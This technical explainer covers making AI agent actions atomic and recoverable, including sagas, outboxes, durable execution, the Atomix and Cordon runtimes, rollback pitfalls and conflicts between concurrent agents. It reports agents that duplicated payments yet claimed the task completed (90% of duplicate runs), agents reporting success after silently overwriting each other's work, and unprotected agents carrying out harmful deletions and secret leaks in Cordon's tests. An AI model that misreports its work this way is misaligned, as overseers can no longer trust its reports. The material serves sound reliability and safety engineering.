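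A compensation can overwrite somebody else's work. Suppose the agent lowers the row from 1,540 to 1,450, a clerk adds a delivery charge of 20, and the saga then aborts. Writing back 1,540 erases the delivery charge. Gray suggested logging the size of the change instead of the old value. Adding 90 to 1,470 gives 1,560, which keeps the clerk's charge. But adding 90 isn't idempotent, so the runtime also needs a unique key to stop a retry from adding it twice.

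Compensations can fail too, as Microsoft warns. A payment run may also read 1,450 before the saga restores the value to 1,540. One way to prevent this is to mark the row as under correction, but this works only if every program that makes payments avoids marked rows.

Restate's *Rollback on Failures* shows how a developer can build a saga around an agent that books travel. Each tool adds its cancellation to a list before it makes the booking, so a crash between the two can't leave a booking without a cancellation. If a step fails permanently, the tool reports this to the surrounding program instead of to the model. The program then runs the cancellations in reverse order, so the model doesn't have to keep track of what to cancel. A cancellation may run twice, or run for a booking that was never made, so Restate advises developers to make it safe in both cases.

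### Try, then confirm or cancel

A saga makes each change and reverses it if necessary. Try-confirm-cancel reserves each change first. Pardon and Pautasso (2014), in *Atomic Distributed Transactions*, use the example of connecting flights on two airlines:

1. The client reserves a seat with each airline. Each reservation has an address for later messages and an expiry time.
2. If both reservations succeed, a coordinator confirms them. Otherwise it cancels any that exist.
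3. If an airline hears nothing before the expiry time, it cancels the reservation itself.

A crash before the second step therefore leaves nothing booked. Confirmation is idempotent, so a coordinator that crashes halfway through can simply confirm again.

The remaining weakness is timing. If one airline confirms but the other's reservation has already expired, the customer is booked for only half the journey, and Pardon and Pautasso leave a person to sort it out. They suggest that the coordinator abort if a reservation is close to expiring. This doesn't work for an agent that waits overnight for a manager's approval when reservations last 15 minutes.

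The method also needs services that offer reservations. Oracle's *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol* describes a product that supports the pattern, but the developer has to write each service to follow the pattern's rules. For invoice 214, the payments system could store 1,450 as a proposed amount and leave the invoice out of payment runs until the agent confirmed or cancelled the change. An edited copy could serve as the reservation for the workbook. The mail server offers no reservation, so the runtime would reserve the other two changes, try to send the email, and confirm them only if the server accepted the email. Even an accepted email can bounce hours later.

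### The transactional outbox

A program that updates a database and then sends a message can crash between the two, leaving the message unsent. A transactional outbox avoids this by using one transaction to change the row and add the message to an outbox table in the same database. A separate program called a relay then reads the table and sends the message. According to *Pattern*, a page on the design, the message goes out if and only if the database transaction commits.

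The relay can crash too. Richardson notes in *Pattern* that if it crashes after sending a message but before recording that it did, it will send the message again when it restarts. The receiver must therefore discard duplicates. For an email, a mail service that accepts unique keys has to do this, because the supplier would see both copies if they arrived.

The outbox can cover the workbook as well. The agent's transaction sets the payments row to 1,450 and adds two outbox entries, one to set the workbook cell to 1,450 and one to email the supplier. The database commits all three changes or none, and after a crash the relay processes any remaining entries. The workbook lags behind the row for a while, which morling.dev's *revisiting the outbox pattern* calls eventual consistency and distinguishes from full ACID guarantees. Before updating the cell, the relay should also check that it still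 contains 1,540, in case a colleague has edited it.

An outbox can only move forward. If the supplier's address no longer exists, the database change has already committed, and somebody has to telephone.

### Durable execution

Durable execution recovers a crashed program by logging and replaying its results, as Mraz and colleagues propose for agents. In *Durable AI Loops*, Ewen, van Dongen and Shilman (2025) explain how their company's software, Restate, does this for agents. The developer wraps each model call and tool call so that Restate saves the result in a journal. If the agent crashes after updating the database, the restarted program gets the results of the finished steps from the journal and then sends the email.

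A program can also shut down while it waits for a person's approval and resume when the approval arrives, so an overnight wait uses almost no computing resources. When Ewen and colleagues described the system in June 2025, parallel tool calls needed extra work because the calls might finish in a different order on the second run.

If the program crashes after the mail server accepts the email but before the journal records it, the program sends the email again unless the server recognises a unique key. Durable execution also doesn't determine whether the changes should be kept or undone. Developers often add a saga for that, and Temporal's *Compensating Actions, Part of a Complete Breakfast with Sagas* recommends compensation for operations that span several services. A developer can program a gate for emails in Temporal, but Mohammadi and colleagues point out that Temporal has no general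 gate for unmodified tools.

| Method | If the run crashes after the database update | If the mail server rejects the email for good | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saga | Restores the row and the workbook | Restores both | Others may already have acted on 1,450 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | Both reservations expire | Cancels both | Services must offer reservations |
| Outbox | Completes the workbook and the email | Keeps 1,450 in both, and a person contacts the supplier | Messages can go out twice |
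| Durable execution | Continues with the email | Follows whatever the developer programmed | A step may repeat if its result was not recorded |

### How Atomix decides when to commit

Mohammadi and colleagues combine several of these methods in Atomix and add a rule for agents that work at the same time. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that declares what the tool touches and which class its effects belong to. A transaction then goes through four stages:

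1. Open. Atomix gives the transaction an epoch, a number that marks its place in the order of work, much like a ticket at a shop counter. If later calls receive higher numbers, the transaction takes the highest. The adapters record everything it reads or changes.
2. Seal. When every tool call has finished, the orchestrator, the part of the runtime that coordinates the agents, closes the record. Any later addition aborts the transaction.
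3. Wait. Atomix keeps a frontier for every resource, a number that shows how far completed work on that resource has progressed. A frontier of 7 on the invoice row means that every transaction with an epoch below 7 that touches the row has committed or aborted.
4. Settle. Atomix commits or aborts. A commit releases the held effects and accepts the changes already made as final. An abort discards the held effects and compensates for the others in reverse order.

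A transaction T can commit when frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r it has read or changed, where e(T) is T's epoch. A resource's frontier can reach 7 once all transactions with epochs below 7 have finished, so transaction 7 never has to wait for itself.

Suppose the correction to invoice 214 has epoch 7, while transaction 5, run by another agent, is changing the invoice's payment date:

| Resource | Frontier | Needed for transaction 7 |
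| --- | --- | --- |
| Workbook | 7 | 7 |
| Row for invoice 214 | 5 | 7 |
| Supplier's email address | 7 | 7 |

Transaction 7 waits, and the email remains unsent. When transaction 5 finishes, the orchestrator moves the row's frontier to 7, and Atomix checks whether the row has changed since transaction 7 read it. It has, so transaction 7 aborts and retries with the new data. If the row had not changed, Atomix would have run any extra check the developer had installed and then committed the transaction.

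Adapters let Atomix work with unmodified tools, but this weakens isolation. Programs outside Atomix can immediately see a database write that Atomix treats as reversible, so a payment run could act on the write before the transaction aborts. Sagas have the same problem.

Atomix also doesn't verify that a change is correct. In a test with 22 invalid changes, it committed all of them at first and none after Mohammadi and colleagues installed a check that recognised them.

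### What the fault tests found

The main recovery test used the retail part of the τ-bench benchmark, in which an agent handles customers' orders for a simulated shop. Mohammadi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and introduced random faults into individual tool calls, including timeouts, duplicate calls and lost replies. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it and left no duplicates or unfinished changes.

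| Method | No faults | 10% of calls fail | 30% of calls fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 60% | 40% | 3% |
| Saga | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| Locks, log and rollback | 60% | 33% | 3% |
| No transactions | 50% | 27% | 0% |

Checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved progress and runs the later steps again, does about as well as Atomix here. At the 30% rate, the two methods differ by one success in 30 tasks (17 against 16). A larger comparison of 114 runs at the 10% rate also found no significant difference. Atomix does much better than the other methods, which succeed only 0 to 7% of the time at the highest rate.

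That lead depends on the timing of the faults. When Mohammadi and colleagues injected faults in bursts of three, at an overall rate of about 12%, Atomix succeeded in 67% of tasks and an agent without transactions in 60%. The gaps also vary by benchmark. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, GPT-5 succeeded in 57% of tasks with Atomix at the 30% fault rate and in 48% with locks, a log and rollback. On OSWorld, where Claude Sonnet 4 operated a desktop computer, the figures were 37% and 32%. The researchers built their own versions of the competing methods in one test program, so the results aren't a ranking of commercial products.

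Much of Atomix's benefit comes from handling lost replies. When the only injected faults were lost replies, at a rate of 10%, Atomix succeeded in 63% of tasks and an agent without transactions in 30%. When the only faults were duplicate calls, the agent without transactions did slightly better, succeeding in 73% of tasks against 67% for Atomix. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at checking for themselves whether an action happened.

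### Emails that should not have gone out

The clearest difference between Atomix and checkpoint replay came from a test with emails. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 transactions that had to abort, 100 for each of five reasons, and counted how often an email escaped anyway:

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomix | 0 | 0% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 | 0% |
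| Locks, log and rollback | 0 | 0% |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 | 40% |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 | 60% |
| Saga | 400 | 80% |
| No transactions | 500 | 100% |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't reach zero by blocking every email. This result depends little on the model, because the runtime holds the email whatever the model does.

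The figure for sagas reflects a design that sends the email before the outcome is certain. Putting the email last would presumably prevent leaks caused by earlier steps failing, but it wouldn't help if the runtime tried several plans in parallel and each reached its last step.

Try-confirm-cancel and the version with locks and a log matched Atomix because the researchers had written code to hold back this particular tool's emails. In a separate test, where they had connected try-confirm-cancel only to the database, emails from abandoned plans escaped. They therefore argue for Atomix partly because each tool takes less work to connect. An Atomix adapter needs about 17 lines of declarations, compared with about 30 lines for locks, a log and rollback and about 50 for try-confirm-cancel. For 20 tools, Atomix needs roughly 340 lines plus about 500 for its own transaction manager, compared with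 roughly 600 and 1,000 for the other two.

Those 17 lines have to be right. If the adapter labels an email as reversible, the gate never closes, which produced the 60% in the table. In 200 trials where the declaration covered too few resources, Atomix let through 66 changes that broke the data's rules. Declaring too many only makes agents wait longer than necessary. Whoever connects a new tool should therefore declare more resources than it seems to touch, and treat its effects as irreversible until somebody has tested the compensation.

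### When several agents want the same order

Mohammadi and colleagues also had four agents work on the same order at once, some trying to cancel it and others to change its delivery address. Locking the order during each tool call doesn't prevent conflicts, because an agent releases the lock after reading the order, and another agent may cancel the order while the first is planning what to write.

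| Method | Conflicting changes per run | Wait on the same order | Wait on different orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomix | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| One lock for the whole workflow | 0 | 112 ms | 45 ms |
| A lock for each tool call | 4.91 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| A check for changes before each write | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| No transactions | 4.97 | 0 ms | 0 ms |

A single lock is safe but delays agents working on unrelated orders, by an average of 2.4 seconds per task with 64 agents. A simple check before each write avoids both problems in the table by rejecting some changes. In a version of the test where GPT-4o-mini did the planning, the check rejected three changes per run with four agents and seven with eight.

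Atomix also makes an agent start again if its data has gone out of date, but its zero waiting time doesn't include the time this takes. In a harder test that added faults and confirmation emails, again with GPT-4o-mini, Atomix waited 635 milliseconds per run, compared with 1,651 for a single lock. In that test, 93% of runs were free of errors with try-confirm-cancel and 90% with Atomix, a difference that was not statistically significant.

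The frontiers work only if the orchestrator moves them at the right time. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately moved them too early, all 200 test transactions committed out of order, and when they never moved them, all 200 waited indefinitely. The prototype runs in a single process on one machine, and how it avoids duplicates after a crash has only been checked with unit tests, which test small parts of a program separately. A company with agents on several servers would need a shared store for the frontiers and a replicated log, neither of which exists yet.

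### Cordon and the check on the whole task

Atomix lets reversible changes happen early and mainly controls when they can become final. Chen and colleagues designed Cordon to hold back as much as possible and then check whether the whole task should go ahead, because checking each call separately can miss a leak.

Cordon writes the agent's changes to shadow copies of the files, so no one else sees the changes, much as with a copy-on-write branch. A shell command runs in a temporary copy of the workspace, and Cordon compares the files before and after to find what the command changed. Cordon therefore covers a script that edits an Excel workbook, which Claude Code's checkpoints do not. Copying the workspace makes commands slower to start in large projects, so Cordon leaves out some folders, such as Git's own records.

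Messages and other external actions go into an outbox. Each entry records the recipient, the content, the agent's authority to send it and a key for detecting duplicates. It also records the content's lineage, the earlier results it came from, so a summary of a confidential log stays linked to that log even if the two share no words.

When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the file changes, the messages, their lineage and the agent's permissions together. For invoice 214, it could confirm that the user asked for one correction and that the agent changed one cell and prepared one email to the right supplier. The update to the payments database would presumably wait in the outbox too, since Cordon's shadow copies cover local files and not a database on another server.

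If the task passes, Cordon writes a manifest of everything it is about to change or send, then moves the files into place. After a crash during this stage, it compares the manifest with the files, and completes the commit if they match or rolls back if they don't. If the crash happens while a command is still running, a person has to review what happened. Cordon doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the earlier attempt failed.

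Chen and colleagues tested Cordon with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 45 risky tasks, such as deleting many files at once or passing on information derived from a secret. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected another five only after the damage was done and missed the rest.

Cordon's designers drew the 45 tasks from five families of risk, chosen because they appear at the level of the whole task, and also built their own versions of the competing defences. The perfect score therefore shows that Cordon handles the problems it was designed for, but is little evidence of how often it would catch others. On two standard benchmarks of harmless work, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it, which suggests that the checks don't often block legitimate tasks. Cordon undid failed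 steps in the rollback tests, but the tests didn't interrupt a commit halfway through, when the manifest matters most.

### Two actions that cannot be undone

Neither system can make two irreversible actions on unrelated services atomic. Suppose the agent has to buy a non-refundable ticket from each of two airlines for a connecting journey, and neither airline lets it reserve a seat before paying. If it buys the first ticket and the second flight then sells out, the traveller has a useless ticket. Reversing the order has the same risk, and so does buying both at once, because one purchase may succeed while the other fails.

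If a task requires two purchases that can't be undone, checking availability beforehand doesn't guarantee that both will succeed, since another customer can take the last airline seat between the check and the purchase. The runtime can confirm that the airline will sell the ticket only by trying to buy it. Delaying both purchases until the rest of the task has succeeded leaves fewer things that can go wrong, but the runtime must still complete one purchase before it can confirm the other.

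Mohammadi and colleagues explain that only the services themselves can remove the limit, by supporting two-phase commit or reservations. A transaction can include one action that can't be reserved if all the others can, provided the reservations last long enough and the runtime can find out whether that action succeeded. For example, if only one of two airlines offers reservations, the runtime can reserve a seat there, buy the other airline's ticket and then confirm the reservation.

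Without any reservations, several partial remedies remain:

- Put the action most likely to fail for good first, and one that the runtime can safely retry last. An agent that pays invoice 214 and emails the supplier should pay first. A bank may refuse a payment permanently, but the runtime can retry an email, and an email saying "paid" would be false if the payment then failed.
- Replace an irreversible action with one that can be cancelled for a while, such as a payment scheduled for the next morning.
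- Let one service do both jobs. If the bank sends the supplier a notice with each payment, the agent doesn't need to send a separate email.
- Keep the irreversible actions in separate transactions and ask a person to approve the second after the first has succeeded.

Atomix releases its held actions one after another. If an action still fails after several attempts, Atomix stops and records which actions were released and which weren't, so that a person can deal with the situation. In 1981, Gray had also planned for a person to step in. If a compensation failed, the system might just send somebody the message "Help, I can't handle this".

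## Is it safe to let an agent continue after a rollback?

It isn't safe to let an agent continue after a rollback without further checks. Even if a rollback restores every saved file and message exactly, it doesn't change anything outside the recovery boundary, so the agent can end up in a situation that never existed. For example, a checkpoint saved just before the agent emailed a supplier about invoice 214 still lists sending the email as the next step, even though the supplier has already read it.

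### The outside world stays in the present

Engineers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002), by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, uses the term "outside world" for input and output devices that cannot roll back, such as a printer, which can't remove a character it has printed. Before a system sends output, it therefore has to make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails afterwards. Engineers call this the output commit problem. A person also might not retype a request after a rollback, so systems commonly save each incoming message before they process it.

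According to the survey, a recovery is sound if the restored state could have occurred in a run without failures, even if it never did. For example, if one program's state shows that a message arrived, the sender's state must show that the message was sent.

Some of these systems recover by replaying logged events, as durable execution does for agents. This depends on the "piecewise deterministic" assumption. The system must be able to identify every nondeterministic event, such as the arrival of a message, and log enough to reproduce it, and the program must always behave the same way between these events. For an agent, the events include the model's replies. Most checkpoint tools query the model again after a restore instead of replaying its earlier replies, so the new ones may differ.

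### The second request may differ from the first

Even when a model is set to always choose the most likely next word, its output can differ between runs because tiny rounding errors in graphics chips can change which word it picks. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects duplicate detection, using Claude Code with the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank that recognised repeated reference numbers. In all ten trials with a restore, the agent sent the transfer again under a new reference number, and the bank paid twice. There were no duplicate payments in ten trials without a restore.

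Computing the key from the request doesn't solve this. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) derives the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and a time window. If the model rewords the email to the supplier, the key changes. Even an identical email gets a new key if the retry falls in the next time window.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out what a retry does after a timeout, assuming that the service enforces keys and the request itself is unchanged:

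| What happened to the first request | Retry with the original key | Retry with a new key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It failed and can't take effect later | One effect | One effect |
| It is still on its way | One effect | Two effects |
| It succeeded, but the result isn't visible yet | One effect | Two effects |

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how often retries produce duplicate writes with recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. When simulated services accepted idempotency keys for every write, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request produced a duplicate. Duplicates occurred in 68% of the 56 retries where the first attempt had no key, and in both retries where the agent made up a new key.

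Checking before a retry helps only if the first request has finished. On services that mostly lacked idempotency keys, the stronger models duplicated an action in 0.5% of cases where only the reply was lost, but in 56% of cases where the request was still on its way. In those cases, they checked for the action, didn't find it and sent the request again. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

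### Five ways to resume from a faithful checkpoint and go wrong

Wu and colleagues call the missing requirement execution continuity. The facts, decisions and effects that an agent carries across a rollback must fit together as they would in some valid run without one. They describe five ways to break it, which the invoice can illustrate:

- Incomplete internal state. The checkpoint omits something the agent needs. The agent corrects the workbook in a temporary folder and records "workbook checked", but the checkpoint covers only the record. After a crash, the runtime rebuilds the folder from the original files. The agent resumes with a successful check and a workbook that shows 1,540 again.
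- Inconsistent checkpoint. The checkpoint covers both parts, but they come from different moments. Cline lets a user restore files and conversation separately. If the user returns the workbook to its state before the correction and keeps the later conversation, the agent may report that the invoice is right.
- Stale external state. The agent's saved beliefs were true at the checkpoint and no longer are. The checkpoint contains a note that invoice 214 is unpaid, and a payment run settles it overnight. In the morning, the restored agent changes the amount of a paid invoice.
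- Unbound nondeterministic replay. The second run takes a different path, but decisions made for the first still apply. A manager approves the agent's draft email, and after a restore the agent writes a different email and sends it under the same approval. Repetition can also hide bad news. An agent that checks ten random invoices may find an error, crash before recording it, then draw ten others and find nothing.
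- Unrecorded external effect. The rollback erases the agent's only record of something it did. The agent may email the supplier twice. Or it may request a new password for a cloud service, crash before noting it down and request another, leaving the first one active with nobody keeping track of it.

All of these can happen even when the checkpoint is intact. A larger checkpoint helps with the first two, but it can't return the supplier or the bank to an earlier state.

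### How often the five failures occurred

Wu and colleagues took 347 tasks from two benchmarks, TerminalBench and AgentBench, and ran each in five frameworks with the DeepSeek-v4 model, for a total of 1,735 runs. They picked a random checkpoint from each run, restored it with the framework's own mechanism and repeated later steps where necessary. The table shows the share of runs in which each failure occurred:

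| Framework | Incomplete internal state | Inconsistent checkpoint | Stale external state | Nondeterministic replay | Unrecorded effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All runs | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

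E2B avoids the first two failures because its snapshots save the machine's disk and memory together. Hermes and Cline save files, but can restore them to a different point in time than the conversation. Even with E2B, half the runs diverged on replay.

Wu and colleagues recorded a failure whenever the mismatch involved something that could change the task's outcome, even if the outcome stayed the same. These figures therefore don't show how many tasks were ruined. The table also can't be used to rank the frameworks, because they save checkpoints at different times. CrewAI, for example, shows no stale external state because its checkpoints came before the agent had relied on anything external. The 2% for unrecorded effects is low because few benchmark tasks involve sending messages or making payments. An agent that handles invoices would presumably have that failure more often.

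Recording an action before performing it, instead of afterwards, does not solve the problem of unrecorded effects, because a failure between the two steps can then leave a payment missing instead of duplicated. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and injected a failure between the steps. When the workflow acted first, 90 recoveries went wrong. When it recorded first, 93 did. These high rates are unsurprising because the researchers placed the failure at the point where it would cause errors.

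Vague wording in saved notes can also mislead an agent after a rollback. "The current amount" may now refer to a different figure, while "1,450 at 10:00 on 3 December" still means the same thing. Across the runs, the researchers found 1,357 phrases that depended on outside context, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state".

Frameworks also differ in whether they repeat finished steps. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) compared their documentation with their behaviour, using scripted workflows without a model. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restore doesn't re-run completed work, but version 1.15.2 repeated completed steps that had outside effects. LangGraph 1.2.9 preserved finished work when it paused for a person, but repeated some of it after a forced crash. LlamaIndex Workflows' documentation tells developers to make earlier steps safe to repeat. For a developer using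 any of the three, the safest assumption is that finished steps may run again.

### The school laptop and the exact checker

A runtime could also check each restore before allowing it. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that does this. It also checks forks, which split a task into branches, and merges.

In their example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. The agent reserves the budget and saves a checkpoint. The school approves one purchase, the agent chooses supplier R, and the runtime authorises the payment. The agent then restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L, and asks to merge the L branch into its current work. The restored workspace shows neither the approval nor the payment. A runtime that relied on this workspace could ask the school to approve the same purchase again, or go ahead with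 L even though R's payment is already authorised.

The checker instead uses a record that the agent can't change. The record must contain four facts:

- the structure of the task and the results it still requires;
- which calls refer to the same action, so that a restored approval request counts as the approval the school already gave;
- what the runtime has already authorised, and how far each call has progressed;
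- which rules govern a call that is under way when the restore or merge takes effect.

For each of the four facts, Zheng and colleagues construct two cases that need different answers but look identical to a checker without that fact. A checker that lacks even one of them therefore cannot always be right.

The check itself has four steps:

1. The checker applies the requested change to the record and lists every order in which the task could finish. It marks each call as either a new authorisation or a reuse of an old one.
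2. It removes the orders that break the school's policy, such as any that pay both suppliers.
3. It removes any order that passes through a point from which some required result could no longer finish safely. It repeats this until nothing more drops out.
4. If no orders remain, it rejects the change and supplies a proof. Otherwise, the runtime allows exactly the orders that remain.

For the laptop, the restored approval request reuses the existing approval. R's payment is already on record, so every order that also pays L breaks the policy, and the checker rejects the merge if the merged task must keep L available. The agent can't avoid the rejection by omitting a required result from its request, because only the school can release a result it required.

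The third step can reject a combination of plans that are each safe alone. Suppose a software team allows two kinds of release. In a normal release, someone approves the software before the agent deploys it. In an emergency release, the agent deploys first and then files a report. The team forbids approval after deployment. If a workflow must keep both kinds possible, the agent has no safe first move. Deploying first rules out a normal release, so the checker removes the emergency sequence. That leaves no way to complete an emergency release, so the checker also removes the normal sequence and rejects the workflow.

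### What the proof covers

Zheng and colleagues verified the core of the design in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. For a finite task whose steps have a fixed order, they proved that the checker accepts a change exactly when a safe way to continue exists. The proof covers two kinds each of fork, restore and merge, and shows that later calls keep the task safe. The paper's appendix extends the result to steps whose order is partly free and proves that all four facts are necessary, but Lean hasn't checked those arguments.

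The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Every tool call must go through the trusted runtime, so the proof doesn't cover a script that contacts the bank directly. The agent must be unable to alter the record, and updates to the record must stay atomic after a restart. Before it checks a change, the runtime needs the possible calls, the orders in which they can occur and their possible results. It must also identify actions correctly. If it treats payments for two invoices as the same action, it will reuse the first authorisation and never pay the second invoice.

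In tests, the checker took no more than 54 milliseconds for tasks with up to 128 possible results. Steps that can happen in any order are harder to check because the number of possible orders grows quickly. Six such steps can finish in 720 orders, which took about 50 milliseconds to list, but ten can finish in more than 3.6 million. The method therefore suits a purchasing procedure with a few fixed stages better than an open-ended request to tidy up the accounts.

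### Keep a log that rollback can't erase

Most runtimes have no such checker. A simpler option is to log outside effects where no rollback can erase them and to tie each approval to the exact version the person approved.

The log has to be kept where no rollback can change it, for example in a separate database that only the runtime can write to. Before the runtime emails the supplier, it records the recipient, the content and a unique key. Afterwards, it adds the mail server's reply. If a restored agent tries to send the email again, the runtime finds the entry and returns the saved reply. If the entry has no reply, the outcome is unknown, and the runtime can either retry with the original key, if the service accepts keys, or ask a person to find out what happened.

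*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) shows why the key and the result should be saved together. In one draft protocol, a service could record a charge but lose the reply, and a retry could then record the charge again. The corrected version saves the key, the cost and the result in one atomic step, so a retry gets the existing result.

The runtime should assign the key, because a model can't be relied on to reuse one. The runtime still has to recognise when a reworded request is the same action. In the ACRFence paper, Zheng and colleagues propose having a second model compare the new request with the log, ignoring reference numbers and times but checking details such as the amount and recipient. The runtime would return the saved reply if the requests match, and otherwise block the new one until the agent explicitly starts a separate branch. They hadn't built this when they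 published the paper, and the second model could misjudge a match.

Even a perfect log of past actions misses some harm. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its changes had taken effect, and the agent continued. It estimates that about 25% of these recoveries left lasting harm (95% interval 16% to 34%). Of the 30 confirmed harmful cases, 20 duplicated an action, four deleted something, and six made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product. Few of the runs used models from 2026, so the rate may be lower now.

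Matching requests by content would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of those 30 cases, but in none of the six with a wrong new change. It would also have blocked legitimate repeats in 30 runs. For example, an agent sometimes has to put a product back in the shopping cart after the shop rejects an order.

This is why approvals need to be tied to versions. When the manager approves the correction to invoice 214, the runtime can store the amount, the recipient, and fingerprints of the workbook and the email. If a restore brings back a different workbook, or the agent rewrites the email, the approval no longer applies and the manager has to review the correction again. A result such as "workbook checked" should also count only for the version the agent checked. Outside facts, such as whether the invoice is still unpaid, should be rechecked just before the agent acts on them.

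Each approval should also work only once. Khan had several processes resume the same paused LangGraph workflow at once, and in most tests all of them carried out the approved action. Requiring each process to claim the approval in a shared store before acting fixed this, because the store accepted one claim and rejected the rest.

The agent also needs an accurate account of what the rollback did and didn't restore. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) told agents that a database change had succeeded when the database didn't contain it. The agents completed 28% of their tasks, compared with 45% when they were correctly told that the change had failed. In a separate test, a truthful note about an earlier error raised the share of remaining items that agents got right from 51% to 66%, while rewriting the history to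 hide the error lowered that share from 50% to 44%. After rolling back the invoice correction, the runtime should therefore tell the agent that the workbook is back at 1,540 and that the supplier has already received the email with the figure 1,450.

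## What goes wrong when several agents edit the same thing?

Two agents that each do their own job correctly can still damage a shared artifact, because either may act on a version that the other has since changed. Suppose agent A corrects invoice 214 while agent B corrects invoice 215, which shows 620 instead of 260 in the same workbook. Each runs a script that loads the whole file, changes one cell and saves the whole file:

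| Time | Event | Invoice 214 on disk | Invoice 215 on disk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | A loads the workbook | 1,540 | 620 |
| 10:01 | B loads the workbook | 1,540 | 620 |
| 10:04 | A saves its correction | 1,450 | 620 |
| 10:06 | B saves its correction | 1,540 | 260 |

B's copy still contained the old figure for invoice 214, so B's save erased A's correction, an error called a lost update. Neither script produced an error message, and both agents reported success. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a test in which four agents wrote to one shared entry at the same time and the last write won. Silent overwrites occurred in all 20 trials.

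A stale read can cause an error even if no agent overwrites another's work. Suppose B is instead preparing a payment forecast in a separate file. It reads the workbook's total, 98,640, at 10:01. A's correction lowers the total to 98,550 at 10:04, and B then saves a forecast that is 90 too high.

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a stale read on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's services. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Another had to create a trial copy of one service, using the version that service was running. The first agent listed the services before the trial copy existed, and the second read the version number before the repair. Both reported success, but the trial copy had the faulty software.

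If either agent had finished before the other began, the trial copy would have ended up with the right version. The result is therefore not what database engineers call serializable, because running the same transactions one after another, in any order, could not have produced it. The agents never changed the same object, so dividing the work between them would not have helped. Anthropic advises users of Claude Code's agent teams to give each agent its own set of files, which prevents lost updates but not stale reads.

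Agents are especially prone to both problems because they wait for the model between reading and writing. If colleagues change a workbook at random, once every ten minutes on average, a program that writes 10 milliseconds after reading has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of acting on old data. For an agent that takes five minutes, the chance is 39%. Agents also tend to read far more than they change, so more of their data can go out of date.

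### A refactoring that went wrong between the agents

Mraz and colleagues call everything a task reads and writes its state footprint. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. Their main example comes from Django, a framework for building websites, where agents had to remove an obsolete argument called "providing_args". One agent changed the central definition, and three others then updated the code that used it. The plan gave the three agents separate parts of the project, but two conflicts remained:

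- Two of the agents edited the same test file, and one agent's test setup silently replaced the other's. The tests still passed, but they were no longer testing what the second agent had intended.
- One agent's code used a stored value that the first agent had deleted. This agent had started after the first one finished, as planned, but the plan didn't record that its code needed the value. The problem appeared only when the final tests failed.

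Mraz and colleagues tested four coding tasks: this refactoring, a pattern-matching bug, a mathematical error and a fault in merging media objects. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 alternated as planner and worker. The researchers compared four ways of ordering the work:

| Method | How the tasks run |
| --- | --- |
| Sequential | One at a time |
| Uncoordinated | In parallel, with dependencies relaxed to save time |
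| Task-ordered | In parallel, but each task waits for those that the plan puts before it |
| Conflict-ordered | As above, and tasks whose footprints conflict also run in a fixed order |

For the Django task, the researchers supplied a human-written plan. Sequential work succeeded. Task ordering took about 40% less time but produced incorrect code. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planner, which identified the missing dependencies and produced a conflict-ordered plan. This plan succeeded with both models, used a similar number of tokens to sequential work, and was 1.23 times as fast. That is a time saving of about 19%, roughly half the saving from task ordering.

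The sample is small, with four tasks and results averaged over five runs, and only the Django task shows the benefit of conflict ordering. In the pattern-matching task, the instructions already contained the important dependencies, and the agents repaired their own errors even without coordination. In the other two tasks, every planner produced a faulty plan with every method. The successful Django plan also drew on an earlier failure, and a team starting a new task would have no such failure to draw on.

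### Separate copies and merging

A common way to keep agents apart is to give each one its own worktree and merge the results later, but many of these merges fail. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) reports on 747 replayed merges, each combining two sets of code changes proposed by agents. Git found conflicting text in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different ones.

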